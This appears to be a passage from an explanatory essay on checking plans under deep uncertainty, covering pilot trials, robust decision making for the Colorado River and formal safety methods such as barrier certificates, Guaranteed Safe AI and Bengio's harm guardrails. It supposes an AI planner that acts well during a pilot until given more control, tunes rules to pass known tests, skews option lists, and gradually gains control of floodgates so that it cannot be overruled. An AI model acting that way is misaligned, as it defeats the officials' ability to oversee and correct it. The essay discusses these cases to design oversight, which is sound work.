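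Biologists can test a gene drive in cages. In 2018 a team in London reported that a drive aimed at a fertility gene spread to every mosquito in the cages within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations died out. Cage tests can't show what would happen to the animals that eat mosquitoes, or how a neighbouring country would react. Some researchers are designing drives that fade out after a limited number of generations. These would allow a field trial, but of a different drive from the one that spreads indefinitely.

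**Some harm appears only after a trial ends.** From the 1940s, doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens or early twenties. A trial that ended at birth couldn't have revealed this. A pilot would also end too soon to reveal the loss of silt in the delta.

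**Some planners may behave differently in a trial.** Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers from West Virginia University found this by measuring exhaust on ordinary drives. An AI planner that can tell a pilot from full use could likewise behave well until the officials expand its role. The officials can make some checks without warning, but they can't hide from the planner that it controls one small gate and not the whole dam. A successful pilot is therefore weak evidence about a planner that might be waiting for more control, and the officials need limits that still hold after they expand its role.

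### Running the pilot

For the resettlement plan, the officials could proceed like this:

1. **Decide what to measure before anyone moves.** They should record family incomes, but also how many families got their payment on time, what land costs, and how the people already living nearby are doing. They should also write down the smallest benefit that would justify the plan. Satisfaction surveys aren't enough. In the trial by Li and colleagues, exam results improved while students' ratings of their courses didn't.
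2. **Choose the families and districts by lot, and let the ministry run part of the pilot.** If the charity's families do well and the ministry's don't, the officials need to fix the ministry's programme before expanding it.
3. **Enlarge in steps.** They might move 50 families, then 500, then the rest, with a comparison group for as long as possible. Each step should wait until the slowest effect that they hope to measure has had time to appear. The step to 500 should concentrate families in a few districts, so that any rise in land prices shows up.
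4. **Agree in advance when to stop.** Someone with no stake in the plan should check the results along the way. Frequent checks can make a useless plan look good, because ten separate tests at the usual 5% threshold give it about a 19% chance of passing at least one. The officials should therefore demand stronger evidence before they declare an early success, but pause at once if families start going hungry.

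An organization can pause a plan before deciding whether it works. After the poor results from 2017, Evidence Action stopped raising money for No Lean Season while a further trial went ahead.

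## Testing a plan against many possible futures

The officials also have to decide how much of the river's water to promise to farms and towns. They cannot test a fifty-year promise in a pilot program, and whether they can keep it depends on how much water the river carries in 2060. Suppose three groups of hydrologists give three different forecasts, and nobody can show which is right. This is deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on a model of the system or on the probabilities in it. A checker can then look for the futures in which the plan fails without first deciding which forecast is right.

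### Two plans in four futures

Under Plan A, officials promise a lot of water, which pays well unless the river dries up and they have to compensate everyone who doesn't get what they were promised. Under Plan B, they promise less. A plan's regret in a given future is how much less it pays than the best available plan would have paid in that future.

| | Wet | Normal | Dry | Very dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
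| Plan A pays | 100 | 90 | 10 | −60 |
| Plan B pays | 75 | 70 | 55 | 30 |
| Regret of plan A | 0 | 0 | 45 | 90 |
| Regret of plan B | 25 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The planner gives the four futures probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03. With these probabilities, plan A has a higher expected value than plan B, 85.9 compared with 70.75. But A's greatest regret is 90, compared with 25 for B, and the case for A depends on probabilities that the hydrologists dispute.

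The checker can work out how wrong the probabilities would have to be to change the choice. If p is the chance that the future is dry or very dry, and the two futures within each pair are equally likely, the average value of plan A is 95(1 − p) − 25p and that of plan B is 72.5(1 − p) + 42.5p. The two are equal when p is 0.25, and B is better above that.

So the checker has to decide whether the chance of a dry or very dry future exceeds 25%, which is easier to argue about than an exact forecast. A hydrologist who puts the chance at 5% and one who puts it at 20% disagree by a factor of four, but both should choose A. The 25% threshold assumes that the chances are split equally within each pair of futures. With other splits, it can lie anywhere between 18% and 36%, so a checker who thinks the chance is about 25% still has a hard decision.

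Choosing the plan whose greatest regret is smallest would avoid probabilities, but a planner could manipulate that rule. Suppose the planner prefers A and adds a reckless plan C, which pays 190 in the wet future and loses 200 in each of the others. Nobody would choose C, but it raises B's regret in the wet future to 115, while A's greatest regret stays at 90. The rule now selects A, though neither A nor B has changed. Officials who use regret should therefore control which plans are on the list.

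### From four futures to thousands

People usually build a model to predict something, using what they know and their best guesses for the rest. Bankes (1993), in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, distinguishes this from exploratory modelling, which uses computational experiments to help people reason about a system they are very unsure of. Each run shows what would happen if one set of assumptions were true. A model that can't predict the flow in 2060 may still show that plan A would fail if the flow dropped by a fifth.

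Steve Bankes worked at RAND, an American policy research institute, where he and two colleagues developed these experiments into a procedure called robust decision making. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, replace the question of what the long-term future will bring with the question of which actions today would serve people's long-term interests. Applied to the dam, the procedure goes roughly like this:

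1. List the uncertainties (such as rainfall and how much water the country upstream takes), the options, the models that connect them to results, and the measures of success. One measure might be that the towns get their full supply in 95% of years.
2. Combine different values of the uncertainties into a large set of futures, and run every plan in every future.
3. Mark the runs in which a plan fails, and look for conditions that the failures share.
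4. Revise the plan so that it does better under those conditions, and see what the revision costs in other futures.
5. Add new futures that might break the revised plan, and repeat until the officials can accept the failures that remain.

Six uncertainties with ten possible values each give a million futures. Running them all would take about 12 days at one second each, so analysts run a sample. For 1,000 runs, they can divide each uncertainty's range into 1,000 equal parts and use every part once, in shuffled order. The sample then covers each range evenly, though it can still miss a rare combination of values.

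### Finding what the failures have in common

Scenario discovery turns a list of 200 failed runs into a short description that is more useful to an official. It often uses an algorithm called PRIM (the patient rule induction method).

Suppose plan A fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. PRIM starts with a "box" containing all 1,000. It tries cutting a thin slice off each end of each uncertainty's range, for example the 5% of futures with the most rain, and makes the cut that leaves the box with the highest failure rate. After many such cuts, the box might contain only futures where rainfall is below 80% of its past average and the country upstream takes more than 15% of the river. If 180 futures meet both conditions and the plan fails in 150 of them, the box has a density of 150/180, or 83%, and a coverage of 150/200, or 75%. Outside the box, the plan fails in 50 of 820 futures, or 6%.

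The officials can now concentrate on two conditions, asking a climate scientist about the rainfall and a diplomat about the neighbours, and leave the other uncertainties for later. Further cuts would raise the density but lower the coverage, so somebody has to choose where to stop. With many uncertainties to choose from, PRIM can also find a box that fits by chance. Running the plan in new futures would reveal this, because the density would drop.

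The analysts chose the futures to cover the possibilities, not in proportion to how likely they are, so failing in 200 of 1,000 futures doesn't mean a plan has a 20% chance of failing. As with plans that must work from every possible start, a single failure is quick to confirm, but there may be no short proof that the plan never fails.

### New rules for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. It has been in drought since 2000, and the rules for its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, had to compare replacement rules without knowing how dry the next decades will be.

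Earlier studies relied on percentages of risk. Maven's Notebook's *A new lens on the Colorado River* (2025) reports that the data behind the new study differ significantly from those used for the 2007 rules. A common older method replayed the historical record from different starting years, so it could never produce a year drier than the driest on record. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) acknowledges that such projections understated the danger and contributed to insufficient protection against the drought. It also reports that research since 2004 has improved predictions only a little.

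The new study used 400 possible sequences of river flow. Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains where they came from:

- 36 replay the flows of 1988 to 2023;
- 64 come from climate models;
- 100 combine a continuing drying trend with larger swings between wet and dry years;
- 50 reshuffle the years of a severe drought in the sixteenth century;
- 150 combine flows from older climate models with ancient patterns of wet and dry years.

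To fill gaps, an algorithm selected the last two groups by repeatedly picking the sequence that differed most from those already chosen. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), the analysts combined each of the 400 sequences with three starting reservoir levels, so each plan went through 1,200 simulations running to 2060.

One measure of success was whether Lake Powell stayed above 3,500 feet. Ten feet below that, its dam can no longer generate electricity and has to release all its water through outlets that engineers don't trust for prolonged use. The table gives the largest yearly cut in deliveries under each plan, including assumed cuts for Mexico, in millions of acre-feet (one acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). The last column gives an average yearly flow for 2027 to 2036, in the same unit. At that flow or less, the lake would probably fall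 below 3,500 feet at least once in that decade.

| Plan | Largest yearly cut | Futures in which Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet, 2027–2039 | Average flow that signals failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 19.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 11.9 |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 35% | 12.5 |
| Preferred (as modelled) | 3.6 | 58% | 10.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 9.3 |
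| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 8.1 |

The last column serves the same purpose as the 25% in the two-plan example. The river averaged 12.1 million acre-feet a year from 2016 to 2025, so the Supply Driven plan would probably fail if the next decade were like the last one. For the Preferred plan, people have to judge whether the average will fall to 10.1. The bureau considers failure "reasonably unlikely" because the driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8. But it also estimates that the ten years ending in 2026 will average about 11.5, a new record low, so the lack of a precedent for 10.1 is not very reassuring.

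The bureau chose its Preferred plan as a compromise. A different plan kept Lake Powell high in the most futures, but larger cuts to protect the reservoirs leave farms and cities with less water. No plan works well in the worst futures. If the flow averages less than 10 million acre-feet, Lake Mead is below its critical buffer level in 49% to 59% of months even under the three most protective plans.

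On 21 August 2026 the Secretary of the Interior adopted a framework based on the Preferred plan. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) sets limits for ten years, including a maximum cut of 3 million acre-feet a year for Arizona, California and Nevada. Within those limits, the department expects to issue detailed rules for two years at a time. It left the details open partly because the seven states that share the river hadn't agreed on them. The simulations had to assume some detailed rules for the whole period, and the department says it may adopt different ones. The 58% is therefore the result for one set of rules under the framework, and later rules could produce better or worse results.

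### Plans that change course

The Colorado framework is an adaptive plan, which leaves some choices until people know more. Such a plan needs signposts, which are things to measure, and triggers, which are the values at which somebody has to act. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a safety valve that keeps emission cuts from becoming too expensive.

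For the dam, the officials could begin with plan B's smaller promises and sell more water after ten years if the flow has held up. Suppose this approach is worth 90, 82, 50 and 25 in the four futures. With the planner's probabilities, its expected value is 82.85, only about three points below plan A's, and its greatest regret is 10. Waiting loses the officials a little value in every future, but they avoid plan A's large loss.

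The Bureau of Reclamation tested plans like this in an earlier study, finished in 2012. RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012) describes how its researchers helped the bureau and the seven states look for weaknesses and compare fixes, using 23,508 futures. The southern half of the basin was in danger if the long-term flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged under 13 million. The analysts then simulated a manager who checks both reservoirs and the last five years of flow every year. Whenever these fall below set values, the manager starts the next project on a list, such as recycling waste water or paying farmers to use less water.

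In follow-up work in 2015, Evan Bloom compared such plans with two that never adapt. Carrying on as before did badly in dry futures, and building everything at once wasted money in wet ones. The adaptive plans were more balanced, though they still led to too little building in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. Bloom also drew up a pathway, a map of which decisions follow from which observations. In one version, managers find an extra 2.1 million acre-feet of water a year by 2030. If the signposts then indicate a severe decline, managers raise this to more than 3.6 million during the 2030s.

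Signposts can be slow to show which future is under way. Bloom simulated a planner who starts out believing there is a 50% chance that flows will decline, a 25% chance that they will decline severely and a 25% chance of anything else. The flows then decline severely. By 2040 the planner has ruled out "anything else" but still isn't sure which kind of decline is happening.

A trigger also has to leave time to act. Suppose a sea wall can cope with a rise of 60 centimetres, the sea rises by one centimetre a year, and a replacement takes 20 years to build. The decision to replace the wall has to be made by the time the sea has risen 40 centimetres. If the rise might speed up to two centimetres a year, the decision has to be made by 20 centimetres. London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, uses signposts of this kind. In 2023, after a review, the Environment Agency brought the deadline for raising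 defences upstream of the Thames Barrier forward from 2065 to 2050.

The officials can approve an adaptive plan without knowing the flow in 2060, but they have to believe that somebody will keep measuring and will act on a trigger even when that is unpopular. If an AI planner reads the signposts, they also have to trust its readings. Fixed triggers that anyone can compare with public measurements are much easier to check than a promise to respond sensibly.

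### What depends on the choice of futures

Someone has to choose the futures, and the choice affects results such as the 58%. The bureau's analysts removed 996 of the 5,600 sequences in one group because they were wetter than anything in three of the other groups, and the analysts considered such high flows dubious. Their algorithm looks for unusual sequences, so it would probably have picked many of these, which would have raised every plan's score for keeping Lake Powell high and lowered scores for avoiding flood damage. But at least half of the 400 sequences used contain a ten-year drought worse than any on record.

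The bureau replies that it uses the percentages to rank plans, not to predict success. Rankings depend less on which futures the analysts choose. If two plans each fail only when the flow drops below some value, the plan with the lower value passes in at least as many futures, whatever the choice. But if one plan fails in droughts and another in floods, their ranking depends on the mix of droughts and floods in the chosen futures. The ranking can also depend on the measure. In the table, Supply Driven passes in a larger share of futures than Basic Coordination but has a worse failure threshold, perhaps because the two columns cover different periods and a single average can't describe a whole drought.

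The thresholds depend less on the mix, and people can compare them with new evidence as it arrives. They still depend on the model, though. All the simulations of the two reservoirs' levels used the same river model, so running 400 futures can't expose an error that affects every run. If rival models exist, analysts can treat the choice of model as one more uncertainty and test the plan in each. The method also can't include a future that nobody has thought of, so passing every test gives much weaker assurance than a guarantee that holds for every disturbance within stated limits.

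Some critics object that the method only hides the probabilities, because to choose between plans A and B, the officials must eventually decide whether a dry future has more than a 25% chance. They do have to decide that, but they need only this one rough judgement, and they make it after learning which probability matters. Without the analysis, they might have spent years arguing about the difference between wet and normal futures, which hardly affects the choice.

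Caution also has drawbacks. If the planner's probabilities are right, choosing plan B over plan A gives up 15 points of expected value. On the Colorado River, caution means less water, and those who lose it have sued. KSL's *The first lawsuit has been filed over feds' new plan* reports that Nevada is suing over cuts of 1.25 million acre-feet a year for the first two years. Arizona joined in October, arguing that the cuts would devastate its economy, according to Myskow (2026), in *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government’s Plan for the Colorado River*. Newsday's *Lawsuit challenges new Colorado River rules* (2026) reports that an environmental group sued in December, claiming that the rules fail to protect two threatened fish in the Grand Canyon.

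Defenders of the method can answer that it shows people what they would give up under a plan before they commit to it. In a comment that Audubon (2026) published, conservation groups welcomed the draft study for no longer assuming that the river would soon recover. But simulations can't determine how much water Arizona should give up to protect a reservoir, because that is a question of fairness and law.

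### Where AI fits in

Machine learning already does part of this work. In the Colorado study, people decided what counted as failure, and the PRIM algorithm searched 15 statistics of river flow, such as the driest year and the wettest decade, for the one that best predicted each failure. The study covers 17 subjects, from electricity to fish, and each took three to six meetings with experts. The formal process lasted from June 2023 to August 2026. Checking a plan this way can take far longer than writing one, but much of the effort goes into a test that later plans can reuse.

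The bureau showed this with a public website, where anyone can design rules for the reservoirs and test them in thousands of futures. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 sets of rules, and their work helped shape the Maximum Operational Flexibility plan. The users didn't need to understand the river as well as the bureau's hydrologists, because the model scored their rules.

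An AI planner could submit thousands of rules to such a test overnight and adjust them until they passed in all 400 futures, so the checker should run the final plan in futures that the planner hasn't seen. AI critics could also help by searching for a plausible future in which the plan fails. The checker would then only have to confirm the failure with one run and judge whether that future is plausible enough to worry about.

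## Checking that a plan avoids harm, apart from whether it succeeds

Even if AI critics search thousands of futures and find none in which the plan fails, they may have missed one. The officials could respond by checking only whether the planner's rule for releasing water could do serious damage, and not whether it will earn as much as promised. Several proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on harm being easier to check than success.

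### Safety and liveness

In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of requirement on a program. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as "the water never rises above the top of the wall". A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "every farm that asks for water eventually gets some". Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made this exact in the 1980s. They treated a history as an endless sequence of states:

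- A requirement is a safety property if every history that breaks it has already broken it at some definite moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it.
- A requirement is a liveness property if every finite history can still continue in a way that meets it.

They also proved that every requirement on a history combines a safety property with a liveness property.

A finite record can therefore show that a safety property was broken, since one reading above the top of the wall is enough. It can't show this for a liveness property, because a farm that has gone 30 years without its water might still get it tomorrow.

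A goal with a deadline is formally a safety property, even though it describes success. "Every farm gets water within 30 days of asking" is an example, because once a farm has waited 31 days, nothing later can undo the violation. Most goals in real plans have deadlines, so Lamport's distinction between safety and liveness doesn't separate avoiding harm from succeeding. It does give officials a reason to put a date on everything a planner promises.

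### Why harm isn't easy to rule out in advance

The officials want to know whether water will overtop the wall before it happens, but a record can show this only afterward. When harm has to be predicted, the logical difference between harm and success mostly disappears. In the beach example, "dig, dig, build" produces a sand castle with probability 0.4375. If a castle would block a drain and the aim were to avoid one, the checker would do the same calculation and get the same number. Computing the chance of reaching a bad state can therefore be as hard as computing the chance of reaching a goal.

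Like other claims about every outcome, "no harmful outcome follows" may also have no short proof.

Harm is in one way harder to check for than failure, because people accept much less of it. A release rule may be good enough if it wastes water one year in ten, but not if it floods the town that often. Lowering the acceptable rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 raises the number of trials needed from 30 to 300,000, by the 3/n rule.

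### Using a cautious bound

Checking that a plan avoids harm is easier when people can leave a wide safety margin. The checker then needs only an upper limit on the possible harm, not an exact forecast.

Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank near a set level. At each step it halves the deviation, and then rain, leaks and pump errors together shift the water level by at most 1 centimetre. The tank overflows or runs dry if the deviation exceeds 10 centimetres. If the deviation is at most 10 now, it will be at most 10/2 + 1 = 6 after the next step. The same argument applies to every later step, so a deviation that starts within 10 centimetres stays within 10, whatever the disturbances.

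There are infinitely many such sequences, so no simulation could try them all. To forecast the exact level at step 1,000, the checker would have to know the disturbances just before it, but the proof requires only a limit on their size. The proof holds even if that limit is wrong by a factor of five, because 5 + 5 is still 10.

If a disturbance can reach 6, the proof fails, because 5 + 6 = 11. The danger is real in this case, since three pushes of 6 in the same direction, starting from the set level, take the deviation to 6, then 9, then 10.5. But a failed proof doesn't always mean a plan is dangerous. If the pushes of 6 always alternate in direction, a tank that starts at the set level never deviates by more than 6. A proof that allows for every sequence of pushes can't rely on this alternation, so a checker who insists on such a proof would reject a controller that works.

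A cautious bound can also prove success if the goal, such as always having enough water in the tank for a day, leaves enough room. It helps little with a claim such as "this is the best possible rule", which leaves no room. People can often choose how much room to leave before a disaster. The officials can keep the reservoir five metres below the top of the wall and accept that they will sell less electricity.

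### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

The tank's proof is a simple case of a barrier certificate. This is a function B that gives every state a number, such that:

- B is at most 0 in every state where the system may start;
- B is above 0 in every state that people want to avoid;
- no possible step leads from a state where B is at most 0 to one where it is above 0.

If all three hold, the system can never reach a bad state. For the tank, B is the size of the deviation minus 10.

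A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at a desired state. It is zero at that state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Without disturbances, the size of the water level's deviation is a Lyapunov function because it halves at each step. With disturbances of up to 1 centimetre, the deviation still falls whenever it is above 2 centimetres, so the water ends up within about 2 centimetres of the set level.

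Finding a Lyapunov function can take some thought even for two tanks. Suppose the deviation in an upper tank, u, halves at each step. The deviation in a lower tank, w, also halves, but gains twice the value u had before the step. If both start at 1, w rises to 2.5 before it begins to fall, so |w| is not a Lyapunov function. But |w| + 5|u| is. After a step, it is at most |w|/2 + 2|u| + 2.5|u|, which is at most 90% of its previous value. A reader can check that 5 works with a line of arithmetic, although somebody had to find it first (any number above 4 would also work).

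Nobody has a general method for finding these functions for a system with hundreds of variables. In its May 2026 plan for the Safeguarded AI programme, ARIA proposes training neural networks to find them where people can't write them by hand. AI would do the difficult search and a small trusted program would check the result, as with Lean proofs.

The check can still take a lot of computation. The third condition must hold in every relevant state, and Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete. The certificate also depends on the model of the system. Delgrange points out that existing methods for learning certificates need an accurate model or fully known dynamics, or don't scale to large systems. He argues that such assumptions fail in open-ended settings.

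### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend guarantees of this kind to powerful AI systems. Their framework has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Nobody has to understand how the AI works or how it found its plan. (They use "safety" more broadly than Alpern and Schneider, for the most important requirements on a system's behaviour.)

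They rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. The table gives three examples for each part.

| | Little assurance | More assurance | Most assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model needed, because the guarantee holds in every possible world |
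| Safety specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for a few properties | A complete account of everything people want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Tests that would eventually cover every input | A proof short enough for people to read |

A plan can combine models of different strength. A plan for the dam could use well-tested physics for the gates and a much looser model for the farmers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible actions, without probabilities, and requiring the plan to be safe for every action in the set. The tank's proof treats disturbances the same way.

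They also require that a specification be possible to satisfy completely. A planner told to minimize flood damage always has a reason to go further, perhaps by exploiting an error in the model. One told to keep the yearly chance of a flood below 0.1% can stop once its plan meets that limit.

The world model may be wrong, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the guarantee can account for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe in the model for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose ε is 0.1% and the operators make one decision a month. The guaranteed probability of safety is then 98.8% over a year, but only 55% over 50 years. This is a good reason to approve the release rule for a year at a time, though somebody still has to justify the 0.1% figure.

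They also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. That may be true, but the model could be inside the planner, where the checkers can't use it. Harm also doesn't always require accurate foresight. The makers of chlorofluorocarbons damaged the ozone layer because they didn't know what would happen. The strongest reply is that every way of judging a plan makes assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets other people dispute them.

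### What ARIA dropped and what it now aims to prove

Dalrymple set up Safeguarded AI at ARIA to put these ideas into practice. According to ARIA, the original plan from early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

The programme has since dropped a large part of this. It cancelled an £18 million strand that would have trained specialised AI to produce the models and proofs, and moved the money to software tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon gain many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every team that applied. ARIA has also stopped counting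 on a timely international agreement about gatekeepers, and now focuses on making society more resilient.

The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is building an open-source toolkit that lets many AI agents write and check proofs together. Its first target is cybersecurity. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA cites an earlier American military programme in which verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood testers' sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

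ARIA hopes to move on to systems in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller have a joint certificate, and it lists water supply as a possible application. For scientific models of the climate or the economy, it suggests the aim may have to change from proving a model correct to proving it consistent, though a consistent model of the delta, for example, could still be wrong about the silt.

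ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers. It doesn't cite a failed attempt to prove something, so the change is weak evidence against Guaranteed Safe AI. But the programme has started with software, where the world model is easiest to write, and a guarantee for a plan with open-ended consequences is still a distant aim.

### Blocking actions that may be harmful

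The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes estimating the probability of harm before each action and blocking the action if the probability is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a committee whose members each have a different theory of the world. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, so the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts. The true probability can't be higher than that, because one of the members is right.

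A real committee would include some absurd theories, so the method considers only plausible ones. Suppose three theories about the valley fit the records to different degrees:

| Theory | Probability, given the records | Chance that the new release rule floods the town |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall stays as it was | 70% | 0.1% |
| Storms get stronger | 25% | 2% |
| A hillside above the reservoir is unstable | 5% | 40% |

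The average chance of a flood, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 2.6%. The cautious method goes through the theories from most to least probable, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share α of the running total, including that theory. If α is 0.1, it drops the hillside theory, because that theory's probability of 5% is less than a tenth of the running total of 100%. The highest remaining estimate is 2%, which is lower than the average. If α is 0.04, it keeps the hillside theory and the highest estimate is 40%. Officials who accept a risk of up to 5% would approve the rule in the first case and block it in the second.

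Bengio and colleagues prove that the method is unlikely ever to underestimate the true risk if α is small enough. If α is less than δ times the probability that the true theory had before anyone saw any data, the chance of an underestimate is at most δ, however long the method runs. For 95% confidence and a true theory that started at 1 in 1,000, this requires α to be below 0.00005. With α that small, the method would also count theories much less likely than the unstable hillside, and one of them will usually predict a disaster.

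An experiment showed the same conflict. A simulated agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion. With α close to 0, the method blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked little, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as the simple average. One of the paper's co-authors, in a forum post also called *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describes the work as "basically maths plus some toy experiments" and notes that it assumes a system that can calculate these probabilities already exists.

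### An AI trained only to predict

Bengio's later work is about how to build that system. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that has received 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). It aims to train a predictor that estimates whether statements are true and has no goals of its own. The training data would record most text as "this person wrote X" rather than "X is true", and training would never reward the predictor for the effects its answers have on the world.

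The same predictor would then check whether its own answers could lead to harm. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing that figure, the system estimates how much more likely harm becomes if the user sees it. The chance that the answer leads to harm is 30%, so the system withholds it.

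The latest theoretical result is an upper bound on the probability that training produces a predictor that hides danger. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (July 2026) prove in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this probability is at most C × R. They group possible predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by.

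The proof takes only a few lines, so the question is whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot, and doing serious harm would take 100 wrong approvals for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration. Independence is doubtful, because a predictor that misunderstands one kind of manipulation would probably make the same mistake with every user.

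For C, they argue that training never rewards harm, so it gives dangerous predictors no advantage. But nobody can calculate C or R directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. They leave experiments to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger systems that act in the world with the predictor's help. For example, an honest predictor that had learned too little about river deltas could still approve a plan that ruins one.

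### Defining harm

A specification has to state what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate, because people sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed. Officials can replace it with something measurable, such as the number of homes flooded, but a planner that minimizes this number may cause damage that nobody is counting, for instance by sending the surplus water over farmland.

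The predictor could consider several readings of "harm" and apply the most cautious plausible one. That helps when the wording is unclear, but it can't cover kinds of harm that nobody has thought of. Bengio and colleagues' theorem takes the definition of harm as given, and they concede that defining harm well enough to withstand a determined optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

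### When doing nothing is dangerous

A plan can't always avoid harm by stopping. Suppose the town faces a 1% chance of a serious flood each year without the dam. With the dam, the chance falls to 0.2%, but there is also a 0.001% yearly chance that the dam collapses. Over 50 years, the chance of a disaster in the town falls from 39% to about 10%. If the officials list "a flood destroys part of the town" as the harm to avoid, the plan to build the dam easily passes the check. If they list "the dam collapses", the chance of harm over 50 years rises from zero to 0.05%, and a strict enough limit would rule the dam out.

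ARIA wants specifications that can limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This gives a plan credit for preventing a harm, but only if that harm is listed. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their rule assumes withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis.

Stopping a plan halfway can be worse than finishing it or never starting. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody should switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is on the road. They want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. At the dam, the backup could be the standard controller, but the officials should test it during a real flood season, since that is when they would need it.

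### Harmless steps in a harmful plan

The early steps of a harmful plan can look innocent. Suppose an AI planner asks for remote control of one floodgate, then proposes to stop paying the crew who can open the gates by hand, and later asks to run every gate. None of these steps causes a flood, but after the last one nobody may be able to overrule the planner.

The officials can deal with some of this by acting earlier, when the water is so high that even fully open gates couldn't keep the largest plausible flood below the top of the wall. A good barrier certificate marks a boundary like this. For control of the gates, the boundary could be that a crew can take over within an hour, which the officials can test every month without warning.

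Small risks also add up. If each action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 25 actions have a 93% chance of causing at least one. In Bengio's experiment, explosions were common at a limit of 10% per action, even when the guardrail used the true risks. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing one overall limit among all the steps. If the officials accept a 1% risk over 600 monthly decisions, each decision can have a risk of about 0.0017%. The total can't exceed 1% even if the risks are related, provided each estimate accounts for the earlier steps. Nobody could measure a risk that small at a real dam, so the estimates again depend on a model.

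### Limits on reach

Another reply is to check what a plan can affect instead of trying to list every harm. The officials might let the planner control one gate, within fixed limits, for one season. It would have no power to buy anything or give orders. Software and locks can enforce most of this, and the checker doesn't have to predict what the planner will do with its permissions. Dalrymple and colleagues give similar examples, such as DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time.

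Limiting a planner's permissions doesn't fully limit its effects. Water from one gate still reaches the delta, and a planner that can only write reports may persuade somebody to act on them. Narrow limits also rule out ambitious plans, such as the decisive acts Yudkowsky has in mind.

Researchers have also tried to make an AI limit its own effects. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind penalised simulated agents for making it impossible to return to earlier situations. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a plate of sushi to a hungry person. An agent penalised for any lasting change from the starting situation took the sushi off the belt so that the person couldn't eat it. The agent had no reason to interfere when the penalty was instead based on a comparison with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

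### A way back

Officials can also ask whether they could undo each step. This may be much easier to check than whether the step does no harm, because a planner can show that a step can be undone by describing how. If the planner wants to lower the reservoir by a third, it can attach a refilling schedule, which a hydrologist can check against the driest years on record.

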